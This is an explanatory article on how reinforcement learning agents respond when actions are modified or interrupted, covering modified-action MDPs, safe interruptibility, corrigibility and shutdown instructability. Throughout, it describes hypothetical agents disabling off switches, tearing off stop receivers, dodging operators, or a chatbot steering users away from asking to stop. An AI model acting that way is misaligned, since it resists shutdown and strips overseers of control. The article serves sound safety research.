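# Whether reinforcement learning agents ignore modifications of their actions

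## Reinforcement learning when the executed action is not the chosen one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The action the agent chooses is often not the one that happens, although the usual account assumes it is. For example, a warehouse delivery robot's shortest route to the drop-off point might cross a loading bay, where an operator sometimes presses a button that makes the robot stop, whatever move it had chosen. The robot earns reward only for deliveries, so every stop reduces the reward it can collect, and the engineers continue training it while the operator is on duty.

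Training could produce two quite different robots. One takes the long way round to avoid the bay or, if it can reach the receiver for the stop signal, breaks it. The other heads straight across the bay, stops when the operator presses the button, and heads straight across again on the next run. This second behaviour is close to what the literature calls safe interruptibility, meaning that an agent interrupted during learning still comes to act optimally for the task without interruptions. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, ask more generally whether the learned behaviour will circumvent the constraints placed on it or take no account of them. Many common training methods do not always produce reward-maximising behaviour, though Langlois and Everitt note that people sometimes assume reinforcement learning always does. If it did, the robot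 would dodge the operator whenever that earned it more reward.

### States, actions and values

The agent's current situation is its state, s. For the robot, this might be the floor cell it occupies and whether it carries a parcel. In each state the agent picks an action a, and the environment responds with a reward r and a next state s′. The agent picks actions according to its policy π, where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. A good policy produces a high return, not just a high next reward. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives later rewards less weight.

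The standard model combining these elements is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P_S(s′ | s, a), a reward function R(s, a) and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Most of the algorithms in this field estimate action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example with three cells in a column, an exit at each end, and two actions, up and down. Entering the bottom exit gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, so the best move is always down. With a discount factor γ = 0.9, going down from the lowest cell is worth 1, because the reward is immediate. Going down from the middle cell is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9,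 and from the top cell 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Going up from the middle cell is worth only 0.9 × 0.81, about 0.73, because the agent then has to come back down from the top. With γ = 0, only the move into the bottom exit has any value. With γ = 1, going up from the middle cell is worth as much as going down, so the values don't favor the shorter route.

In every state, a greedy policy picks the action with the highest value. An agent that always acts greedily may never correct its wrong initial estimates, so agents also have to explore. A common method is the ε-greedy policy, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise.

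### Two update rules

The agent has no table of correct values to begin with and must estimate them from experience. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm known as Q-learning changes its estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η ( r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

The expression in the large parentheses is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action b in the next state. The learning rate η sets how much of that difference the update adds to the old estimate. In Murphy's column of cells, all estimates start at zero and η is 1. The first episode that ends at the bottom exit sets the value of "down" in the lowest cell to 1. The second sets it to 0.9 in the middle cell, and the third sets it to 0.81 in the top cell, so value spreads backwards from the reward.

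Sarsa, which Rummery and Niranjan introduced in 1994, differs from Q-learning in a single term:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η ( r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a′ here as the action the agent actually takes in s′, whereas Q-learning uses the greedy action. Sarsa is named after the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′. Suppose the agent moves down from the middle cell to the lowest, and a random exploratory move then sends it back up. Going up from the lowest cell is worth 0.81. Q-learning's fresh estimate for the move down from the middle cell is still 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because "down" remains the best action in the lowest cell whether or not the agent took it. Sarsa's fresh estimate is 0.9 × 0.81, about 0.73.

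Sarsa is therefore an on-policy method, meaning it learns the values of the policy the agent is following, including its exploration. Q-learning is off-policy and learns the values of the best policy, regardless of what the agent is doing. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* points out that such a learner can find the optimal policy even while acting at random, provided it explores enough. It can also learn from old logs. However, on-policy methods are usually more stable when a neural network replaces the table of values, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

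The standard illustration is a grid in which the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff. An ε-greedy agent following that path occasionally steps off by accident. Q-learning still settles on the edge path because its estimates assign each cell the value of the best next move, which is never the step off the cliff. Sarsa's estimates include the accidents, so it settles on a path farther from the edge. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, the accidents disappear and Sarsa also converges to the optimal values.

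The cliff example is a small version of the warehouse example, with random slips in place of the operator. Langlois and Everitt found that whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy does not predict whether it adapts to interference or disregards it. One way of extending Sarsa keeps it on-policy, yet it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Finding what does predict the outcome requires a model that represents the chosen action and the resulting action separately.

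### The modified-action MDP

The intended action is the one the agent's policy selects, and the executed action is the one that takes effect in the environment. An action modification is anything that makes the two differ. Langlois and Everitt define a modified-action MDP as a pair (M, P_A), where M is an ordinary MDP and P_A is an action-selection function. P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π.

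At each step of such a process, the agent submits its policy, and the action-selection function turns that policy and the current state into an executed action. The environment then produces a reward and a next state, both of which depend on the executed action alone. The learner observes the executed action, the reward and the next state.

If nothing interferes, P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) and the model is an ordinary MDP. Otherwise, there are two different policies. The virtual policy is π, which the agent has learned. The empirical policy is P_A(a | π, s), the distribution of executed actions, which an observer would reconstruct from a log of the robot's movements. In the loading bay, the virtual policy may be "always forward" while the empirical policy is "forward seven times in ten, otherwise stop".

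A random override has the form

P_A(a | π, s) = (1 − p(s)) π(a | s) + p(s) u(a | s)

where p(s) is the chance of an override in state s and u is the distribution from which the substitute action comes. For the warehouse operator, u puts all its weight on "stop", and p might be 0.3 in the bay and 0 elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt use a harsher override in one of their test environments, a small grid in which the agent may walk over a bottle of whisky. From then on, a random move replaces the policy's own with probability 90%. The random moves lean away from the goal: down and left come up 40% of the time each, up and right 10% each. An agent whose virtual policy is to go right with certainty will in fact go right on 19% of its steps, 10% because its own choice goes through and 9% by luck.

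A constraint that depends on the state works differently. Let A_C(s) be the set of actions that the constraint allows in state s. Then

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z(s, π) if a is in A_C(s), and 0 otherwise

where Z(s, π) is the total probability that π gives to the allowed actions. Dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the robot's policy is forward with probability 0.6, left with 0.3 and right with 0.1, and the constraint forbids forward. Z is 0.4, so the robot goes left with probability 0.75 and right with 0.25.

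If a policy puts all its probability on forbidden actions, Z is zero and the formula leaves the executed action undefined. A greedy policy can easily do this, so a practical filter needs a substitute action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods with formal safety guarantees, describes the usual arrangement, in which the system checks each intended action and replaces any that fails with either a random safe action or one from a failsafe controller, which may be a human. With "stop" as the fixed substitute, the robot in the example would go left with probability 0.3, go right with probability 0.1 and stop with probability 0.6. Two filters that forbid the same move can therefore produce very different empirical policies, depending on what they substitute for it.

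Filters of this kind are used in training robot controllers. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) calls the intended action "uncertified" and the executed one "certified", and warns that the agent may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it. This dependence is harmless if the filter is permanent, but it matters a great deal for a system such as a self-driving car whose supervisor corrects it only during training.

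The model also covers many cases with no supervisor. A worn motor may turn some "left" commands into "forward". Exploration noise is another example, if one treats the greedy policy as the virtual policy and the ε-greedy behaviour as the empirical one. Engineers sometimes compress a policy, for instance by rounding the numbers in its neural network so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and P_A then gives the action probabilities of the rounded network. An agent may also damage itself and become unable to perform some actions reliably.

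Compression shows why P_A takes the whole policy as input and not just the intended action. Rounding a single weight can change the agent's behaviour in every state, which no rule of the form "replace this action with that one" would capture. The same generality lets the model include a supervisor who inspects the inside of a policy network and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. However, P_A depends only on the policy and the current state, so any lasting condition has to be part of the state. In the whisky grid, for example, the state records whether the agent has drunk the bottle.

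### Three objectives that normally agree

There are several ways to specify what a training method should find, and in an ordinary MDP they all give the same result.

Reward maximisation is the most direct: choose the policy with the highest expected return. Bellman optimality, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, asks instead for action values that satisfy the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E( max_b Q(s′, b) )

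and for a policy that is greedy with respect to them. The E stands for the average over possible next states. Q-learning's update is a sampled version of this equation. The policy-value objective, which underlies Sarsa, starts from the values of a particular policy,

Q_π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E( Q_π(s′, a′) ), with a′ drawn from π

and asks for a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values.

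The optimal action values are the only solution of the Bellman optimality equation, as Murphy explains, so acting greedily on that solution yields the highest possible return. If a policy is greedy for its own values, the next action a′ that it draws is the best one available under those values. Q_π(s′, a′) then equals max_b Q_π(s′, b), and the policy-value equation becomes the Bellman optimality equation. The policy must therefore be optimal. *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (2026) notes that this property lets one check whether a policy is optimal by looking at its own action values, without comparing it with every other policy.

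The reasoning so far assumes that the executed action is the intended one. Langlois and Everitt prove that when an action-selection function can make the two differ, the objectives no longer necessarily lead to the same policy. The policy-value objective splits in two, because "the next action" in its equation can mean either the intended action (virtual policy value) or the executed one (empirical policy value). The objective used in training determines whether the warehouse robot crosses the bay as though unwatched or plans around the operator.

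## Deciding which modifications the agent should ignore

Before predicting how a trained agent will respond to modified actions, an engineer has to decide which response would be good, because ignoring the modification is right in some cases and harmful in others. The self-driving car that has a supervisor only during training should learn to drive as if no one will correct it. But an agent that can damage itself should take the modification into account, and Langlois and Everitt want it to recognise the danger and stay away from it.

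| Modification | Response wanted | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| An operator interrupts the agent | Ignore it | The agent dodges the operator or disables the switch |
| A supervisor overrides actions during training only | Ignore it | The agent relies on corrections that later disappear |
| The agent damages itself | Avoid it | The agent accepts a lasting loss of control for a small reward |
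| Hardware permanently limits the agent | Plan around it | The agent chooses moves that it cannot carry out reliably |
| A stop comes at a known time | Prepare for it without resisting | The stop catches the agent halfway through a job |

The action-selection function does not distinguish an operator's intervention from a motor fault, since both may turn "forward" into "stop" three times in ten. The difference is that the designers want the operator alone to decide how often the stops happen, whereas they don't want the motor to fail at all. Training objectives do not capture this difference. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the algorithms that left an off switch alone also drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

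Deciding whether an agent should ignore a permanent safety filter is harder. An agent that takes the filter into account wastes fewer moves, but this ability may also help it get past the filter. Langlois and Everitt point out that safety constraints are easier to apply when the learning algorithm ignores them. An engineer therefore has to judge whether wasted moves or a weakened filter would be worse.

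### The robot that stays inside

Orseau and Armstrong gave a clear case for ignoring interruptions in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which describes another warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6, or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, so the only question is whether these interruptions distort what the robot learns.

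The task has two states, inside and outside. Sorting keeps the robot inside, and the step of going outside earns a reward of 0. Suppose a whole trip, out and back with a box, takes as long as one round of sorting. In dry weather a trip is worth 1 and sorting is worth 0.6, so the robot should go out. If rescues end half of the trips, a trip is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average, so the robot should sort instead. Sorting is the better choice whenever rescues end more than 40% of trips.

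These figures depend on how one counts time. If going out and carrying a box in took one step each, a dry trip would earn only 0.5 per step, so the robot should sort boxes even where it never rains. The example also works if the robot can stay outside and bring in box after box, which earns close to 1 per step in dry weather. If the robot has an even chance of being rescued at each step outside, it brings in one box per rescue on average, which takes three steps, including the step spent going out again. That comes to about 0.33 per step, well below 0.6.

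*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* demonstrates that deleting the record of every interrupted trip can introduce a bias of its own. Deletion would work in the rain example, since only the dry trips would remain. But suppose a ramp leads half the time to a yard where the robot earns 1, and half the time to a flooded yard where it earns nothing. The ramp is worth 0.5, less than sorting. If an operator always interrupts the robot in the flooded yard and the engineers delete those episodes, the robot earns 1 on every remaining trip over the ramp. It then learns to prefer the ramp, which would be a mistake even if nobody ever interrupted it.

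### Making the interruption a change of policy

When a person picks up the robot, the robot learns about the rescue as it would any other possible result of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong begin by taking the interruption out of the environment. They propose that it temporarily force a different policy on the agent, such as "drive back inside and stop", so that each action keeps its usual result. Carrying in a box earns a reward of 1 and driving back empty earns 0, whatever the weather. In the log, the robot appears to have decided to turn back.

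They say this solves half of the problem. A learner that averages over what the agent does next, as Sarsa does, will still give the trip outside a lower value because of the times it ended in an empty drive home. The other half of the solution is to use a learner that does not average this way.

They describe an interruption scheme with three components, ⟨I, θ, π_INT⟩:

- I(h) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether an interruption should start after the history h. It might be 1 when a sensor detects a cliff edge or when the operator sends a signal by remote control.
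- θ_t, also between 0 and 1, caps the probability of an interruption at time t.
- π_INT is the policy that takes over, for example by stopping all motion.

If π is the agent's own policy, then with interruptions it follows

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t I(h)) π(a | h)

In modified-action MDP terms, π is the virtual policy and INT_θ(π) is the empirical policy. The formula is a random override with p = θ_t I and u = π_INT, but the override may depend on the whole history and the cap changes over time.

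Orseau and Armstrong define θ_t as the probability that the agent obeys a button press, not the probability that somebody presses the button, and they treat it as part of the agent. With θ_t = 0.9, the agent ignores one press in ten on average. They allow this because the agent has to explore. If the operator stopped the robot every time it went out, it would never carry a box or learn what reward carrying one earns. Some early presses therefore have to fail, and θ_t must approach 1 as training continues.

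This condition is awkward for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong show that θ_t = 1 − c/log t, with c at most 1, rises slowly enough for learning in an MDP. With c = 1, about 14% of presses fail after a thousand steps and 7% still fail after a million. Another schedule is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current state. With c = 1, this reduces failures to 1% in a state the agent has visited 10,000 times. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but leaves less exploration. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee. If the button must work every time, the agent would have to experience the blocked actions in some other way, such as in a simulator.

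### The definition of safe interruptibility

Suppose an agent has run with interruptions for t steps and will never be interrupted again. The agent is safely interruptible if the gap between its learned policy's future performance and that of the best possible policy shrinks to zero as t grows.

To put this in symbols, let V_t(ρ, σ) be the expected discounted return from time t onwards when policy ρ produced the history up to t and policy σ then takes over. Let π* be the optimal policy for the task without interruptions. A policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π_INT, there is a sequence θ_t approaching 1 such that

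V_t(INT_θ(π), π*) − V_t(INT_θ(π), π) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1, in every environment of the class under study. Here π can be a learning policy that keeps changing with experience. Orseau and Armstrong call this the strong form. In the weak form, only the average of the difference over the first t steps has to go to zero, which leaves room for agents that never stop exploring.

Both terms start from the same history. If the robot has already driven a crate into a wall, the definition compares its policy with the best policy for a robot standing beside a broken crate. Orseau and Armstrong need this because an agent in a general environment can make mistakes during learning that no later policy could undo. The definition therefore constrains how the agent eventually behaves, but does not limit the damage or delay while it learns.

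An agent can act optimally under interruption and still fail this test, as Orseau and Armstrong prove with a two-state example that uses a discount factor of 0.5. In the starting state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there. Action a gives 1 and leads to a second state, where a gives 1 again but an interruption forces b, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions come at least half the time in the second state, the average reward at the second step is at most 0.5. Even with a reward of 1 at every later step, the total would be at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Always choosing b in the starting state is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, which is better than a with these interruptions but worse without them.

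An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives therefore settles on b. It never enters the second state, so it is never interrupted. Even if the interruptions then end permanently, this agent will forever collect 1.8 when 2 is available.

The safely interruptible agent chooses a and gets less than 1.8 for as long as the interruptions continue. Similarly, the warehouse robot that keeps going outside earns 0.5 per trip when it could earn 0.6 by sorting. If the rain and the rescues were permanent and only the reward mattered, the robot should stay inside. Ignoring interruptions makes sense only if they are temporary or outside the task, or if the operator's freedom to intervene is worth the lost reward.

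Indifference alone is weaker than safe interruptibility. A robot that stood still whatever happened would be indifferent to interruptions, but it would not be safely interruptible, because it would never become good at its job. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and a slightly altered Sarsa are both safely interruptible in an MDP.

### What an indifferent agent leaves undone

In a test environment from DeepMind (2017), an agent can head for its goal across a tile where an interruption may stop it, or it can first use a button that disables the interruption. DeepMind wants the agent to risk the interruption. An indifferent agent does, because the detour to the button would take time and gain nothing in a task without interruptions.

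But if the button lay on the shortest path, the same agent would walk over it and disable the switch, because it considers only how quickly each path leads to the goal. For the delivery robot in the loading bay, the equivalent might be a stop-signal receiver that keeps catching on door frames. If tearing the receiver off saves a second on every run, and keeping it earns no reward, then tearing it off is part of the optimal policy for the task without interruptions.

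Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already proved a result of this kind for agents that plan by maximising a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Their agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. A correction to its utility function makes a press and no press equally good for it in expectation. Until it observes the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that believes nobody will press it. Suppose one first action is better by ε for the ordinary task, and another is better by δ for shutting down properly. The agent chooses the one that gains ε, however small ε is and however large δ is. An agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site would not give up any performance on its ordinary task to make the machines halt when someone pressed the button.

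The same reasoning applies to a safely interruptible agent, since it also ends up acting as if no interruption were coming. Soares and colleagues want much more. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and ensure that any new agents it builds remain correctable. Indifference removes the agent's reason to fight the operator over the button, but gives it no reason to repair the button or build one into a successor.

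Soares and colleagues do not have an answer to how much effort an agent should spend on keeping its off switch working. They reject "at all costs" because an agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. They also note that this demand is in tension with wanting the agent to carry on with its ordinary task until someone presses the button.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned the wider demand into conditions on what an agent does and causes, which are easier to test than its intentions. They use the example of a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new window after the user has asked. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown, S = 0 that the system and any helpers it has created actually shut down, and U the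 human's utility. A policy is "shutdown instructable" if it satisfies three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that one sets the request by intervention, whatever the agent did earlier to influence it. The system must then shut down with certainty.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the agent continue has lower expected utility than stopping it.
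- Caution: E(U_{S=0}) ≥ 0, so shutting the system down would not leave the human below a neutral level of utility. This rules out agents that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that any policy meeting all three conditions has non-negative expected utility for the human. A robot that tears off its receiver fails the obedience condition. A robot that leaves the receiver alone but lets the operator's camera feed freeze may fail the vigilance condition, because the operator can no longer see when to press.

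They class interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues studied. For utility indifference, they can prove only a weaker form of shutdown instructability, and only under strong assumptions. One is that nothing the agent does in pursuit of its ordinary task prevents it from shutting down later. Another is that pursuing the task leaves the human vigilant. In the warehouse, both assumptions would be reasonable if the robot's work never brought it near the receiver or the camera.

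Carey and Everitt's own definition is hard to apply directly. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and an engineer who had that function could simply train the agent to maximise it. They acknowledge this, and see their definition as a precise target for methods that work without full knowledge of human values.

### Preparing for a stop without resisting it

An agent should prepare for some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that is stopped for an hour every night at 2 am, and one that is told in advance when it will be stopped. They want the agent to accept such interruptions and also to arrange its work so that stopping does as little harm as possible. A delivery robot indifferent to the 2 am stop would set out across the loading bay with a parcel at 1:59 and block it for an hour. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions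 may need a completely different solution.

Causal indifference, a method that Taylor proposed in 2016, has some of the right structure. In Carey and Everitt's version, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

E(R_N | do(H = 1)) + E(R_S | do(H = 0))

where H = 1 means that no shutdown request comes, R_N rewards the ordinary task and R_S rewards shutting down properly. The agent plans for both possibilities. Because "do" fixes the request in each term, nothing the agent does can change how much either possibility counts. Suppose that tearing off the receiver gains 0.01 if no request comes and loses 5 if one does. An agent with utility indifference would consider only the 0.01 and tear it off. A causally indifferent agent would keep the receiver, and it would still have no reason to encourage or discourage a request. However, the method does not give the agent a reason to keep the human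 properly informed.

Carey and Everitt analyse a single shutdown request, so their results do not directly settle the 2 am case. If the timetable is fixed, the engineer may be able to take a simpler approach, which is to include the time of day in the state and treat the nightly stop as part of the environment. The robot then learns to finish its deliveries before two. However, if the robot can reach the clock or the switch, the original danger returns, because the robot now gains from preventing the stop. It is therefore safer to model only the scheduled stop this way and to keep treating the operator's unscheduled interruptions as action modifications.

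### Indifference as part of a larger problem

One reply to these objections is that indifference was meant to deliver only part of corrigibility. Armstrong co-wrote both *Corrigibility* and the paper on safe interruptibility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where his three co-authors on *Corrigibility* worked, took the same view in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016). It described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility, indifference to interventions that change an agent's policy. Utility indifference addressed another piece, interventions that change the agent's goals. *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents* similarly distinguishes safe policy change from safe value change, but it uses "corrigibility" only for safe value change, a much narrower sense than that of Soares and colleagues.

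Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, a 2017 encyclopedia entry, agrees that this is a subproblem but thinks it leaves out the most dangerous cases. In his view, the method changes only what an agent learns after an interruption, so it does not help with an agent that foresees its first one. He adds that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it. The objection about foresight is too broad, because Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weak form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that plans ahead in any deterministic computable environment. But that agent plans as if its own policy will always be in control. The objection does apply to an agent whose model of the world includes its off switch and the people who use it.

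The reply fairly describes what Orseau and Armstrong set out to do, but the gaps remain. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as an open problem how to build an agent that wants to preserve its button yet tries neither to cause nor to prevent its use. Nayebi (2026) still starts from the five formal requirements of Soares and colleagues to define corrigibility. Even a simple agent could tear off its receiver if the switch got in the way of its ordinary work. Engineers who choose indifference therefore have to look after the switch themselves, by mounting it where the robot's work will not disturb it and testing it regularly.

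## Objectives that leave the modification out

An engineer who wants a robot to ignore its operator may not have to add anything to the training method. Bellman optimality and virtual policy value each have the same solutions whether or not anything modifies the agent's actions. The proofs are short because neither objective contains the action-selection function P_A.

### The Bellman optimality equations

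For a modified-action MDP, Langlois and Everitt write the Bellman optimality objective as two equations that must hold together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E( max_b Q(s′, b) ), with s′ drawn from P_S(s′ | s, a)

π(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s, a)

In the first equation, a is the executed action, and the reward and the next state depend on it alone. If the robot stops in the loading bay, it stays there and receives no reward, whether it chose to stop or the operator pressed the button.

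The remaining term, max_b Q(s′, b), covers what happens from the next state onwards. It does not include P_A, although an override in s′ would change which action the robot executes there. The maximum is taken over every action in s′, including any that a constraint forbids or an operator usually prevents, as if the agent could execute whichever is best. The second equation picks an action in the same way.

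P_A therefore appears in neither equation, and together they are the Bellman optimality equations of the ordinary MDP M. So Q and π satisfy the objective on (M, P_A) if and only if they are an optimal value function and an optimal policy for M. Langlois and Everitt prove this in one sentence as Proposition 2 and count it among their more significant results.

Some numbers for the loading bay make this concrete. Suppose the robot stands at the entrance and can deliver its parcel in two steps by going across the bay, or in three by going round. Delivery earns 1, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.9. The operator is unusually busy and stops the robot on 90% of the steps it begins in the bay. The Bellman optimality equations give these values:

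- In the bay, "forward" delivers the parcel at once and is worth 1.
- In the bay, "stop" is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the best next action is "forward".
- At the entrance, "across" is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- At the entrance, "round" is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

So the robot goes across. Its calculation didn't use the 90%, so it would make the same choice at 10% or 99%. But the reward it actually gets does depend on that probability. If v is the true value of being in the bay, then v = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v, which gives v ≈ 0.53. Going across is therefore actually worth about 0.47, much less than the 0.81 for going round.

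The whisky grid works the same way. In the original version, from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), the agent gets −1 for each step, 5 for the whisky and 50 for the gold at the goal. The whisky is on the direct path, so if every intended move went through, drinking it would add 5 without requiring extra steps. The optimal policy for the unmodified problem is therefore to drink. The random moves that follow drinking are part of P_A, and the equations leave them out.

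### Q-learning with an operator on duty

Q-learning estimates the solution of these equations from experience. Langlois and Everitt's version for modified actions updates the value of the executed action and is otherwise standard Q-learning.

The operator does affect the data. In the bay, the log contains about nine stops for every move forward. But each logged action updates only its own entry. The operator changes how often the robot updates each entry, and so how quickly it learns, but not the value that the entry approaches. With enough moves forward, the estimate for "forward" still reaches 1.

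Orseau and Armstrong used this property in 2016 to prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible (Theorem 14). The interrupted policy INT_θ(π) generates the data, and it keeps trying every action in every state, which is enough for Q-learning's estimates to converge to the optimal values. The agent's own policy explores less over time and becomes greedy with respect to these estimates, so it approaches the optimal policy for the task without interruptions.

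Proposition 2 holds for any P_A, not only for interruptions. An agent that satisfies the Bellman optimality objective therefore disregards the rounding of its neural network, or a supervisor who reads that network, just as it disregards a button.

### Taking the next action from the agent's own policy

The virtual policy value objective replaces the maximum with the action that the agent's own policy would choose:

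Q_π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E( Q_π(s′, a′) ), with a′ drawn from π

π(s) = the action a with the highest Q_π(s, a)

R and P_S again depend only on the executed action a, and a′ comes from the virtual policy, so P_A does not appear here either. These are the ordinary policy-value equations for M, in which a policy that is greedy with respect to its own values is optimal. Langlois and Everitt rely on the policy improvement theorem for this optimality.

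The theorem compares two policies, π and ρ. Write V_π(s) for the expected return of π from state s. Suppose that in every state, taking one action from ρ and then following π is at least as good as following π throughout:

Q_π(s, ρ(s)) ≥ V_π(s) for every s

Then ρ is at least as good as π from every state. If an agent follows π, letting ρ choose its first action instead cannot lower the return. Letting ρ choose the second action as well cannot lower it either, by the same inequality applied in the state the agent has reached. Repeating this step eventually lets ρ choose all the actions that still have noticeable weight after discounting.

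The argument also works with the inequality reversed. If π is greedy for its own values, no action in any state s is worth more than V_π(s), so Q_π(s, ρ(s)) ≤ V_π(s) for every policy ρ. Switching to ρ one step at a time can then never raise the return, so no policy is better than π. It follows that Q and π satisfy the virtual policy value objective if and only if they are an optimal value function and an optimal policy for M (Langlois and Everitt's Proposition 3). Langlois and Everitt cite Sutton and Barto's standard textbook for the theorem. *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto* (Flemming, 2024) supplies the proofs that the book leaves out.

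As an example of this improvement, suppose the loading-bay robot starts with a poor policy of going round at the entrance and stopping whenever it is in the bay. Entering the bay is then worth 0, because the robot would stay there for ever. Moving forward from the bay is worth 1, so the greedy policy changes "stop" to "forward". Going across is then worth 0.9 and going round is still worth 0.81, so the next greedy policy goes across. This third policy is greedy for its own values, so the process ends, and the operator's 90% has again made no difference.

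### Safe Sarsa and Virtual Sarsa

A learner can pursue this objective with a small change to Sarsa that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa. It keeps Sarsa's update rule but samples a new a′ from the agent's own policy in s′. Suppose the robot drives into the bay and the operator stops it. Ordinary Sarsa would use the value of "stop" in its update for "across". Safe Sarsa samples an action from its policy, gets "forward", and uses the value of that instead. The robot still stops, and the stop still updates the entry for "stop" on the following step, but it doesn't affect the value of having entered the bay.

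Orseau and Armstrong prove in Theorem 17 that Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible. They note that its update has the same average effect as that of ordinary Sarsa without interruptions. This effect does not depend on θ, the cap on the interruption probability, so the estimates approach the same values whatever θ is. Those are the optimal values as exploration fades, and the rest of the proof follows the one for Q-learning.

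Langlois and Everitt prove that their Virtual Sarsa, which makes the same update for an arbitrary P_A, converges to the optimal values of M under conditions similar to those for Q-learning. Neither algorithm needs to be given P_A or to detect overrides. Each needs only the executed action and its own policy, from which it can sample any number of actions.

Drawing a′ at random adds noise to the estimates. Expected Sarsa avoids this by averaging over the possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities. *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, by van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues, shows that in a deterministic environment its updates have no variance, which permits a learning rate of 1. The paper analyses ordinary MDPs, where there is only one policy to average over. With modified actions, an engineer would have to choose between weights from π and weights from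 P_A. Weights from π give the virtual policy value objective, and so an indifferent agent. Weights from P_A would make the objective account for the operator's modifications. In practice the agent usually knows π and not P_A, so the indifferent version is easier to build.

### Why off-policy learning is not the explanation

Before 2021, researchers gave a different explanation for why Q-learning ignores interruptions, which was that it learns off-policy. According to Orseau and Armstrong, Sarsa learns the value of its behaviour with interruptions included, while Q-learning does not. Leike and colleagues repeated this explanation a year later, though both papers noted that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

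Leike and colleagues' experiments seemed to support it. They trained Rainbow, which combines Q-learning with a neural network and several refinements, and A2C, an on-policy method. In the off-switch grid, A2C learned to disable the interruptions, while Rainbow ignored them. In the whisky grid, Rainbow drank the whisky, while a copy that used Sarsa's update learned to walk round it.

These comparisons changed two things. Switching an agent from Q-learning's update to ordinary Sarsa's made it on-policy instead of off-policy, but also made it use the executed next action in its estimates. Virtual Sarsa makes only the first change. It follows its current policy, except when the environment overrides its actions, and learns that policy's values without taking a maximum over actions. Langlois and Everitt therefore class it as on-policy, yet it has the same solution as Q-learning. In their versions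 of the off-switch and whisky grids, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both left the switch alone and drank the whisky.

One could object that Virtual Sarsa is not really on-policy. When an operator intervenes, the data come from the empirical policy, but Virtual Sarsa learns the values of the virtual policy. On this reading, any intervention makes it off-policy, and the older explanation gives the right answer for it. The 2016 paper can be read this way, since it presents Safe Sarsa as another use of the off-policy property.

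But the older explanation then fails in the other direction, because off-policy learning can account for modifications. An engineer who knows how often the operator stops the robot in each state could use logs from a robot that moved at random to compute the values of the current policy with the stops included, by drawing each a′ from P_A. This is off-policy learning by any definition, since neither the current policy nor the operator produced the logs. The stops would still lower the value computed for the bay.

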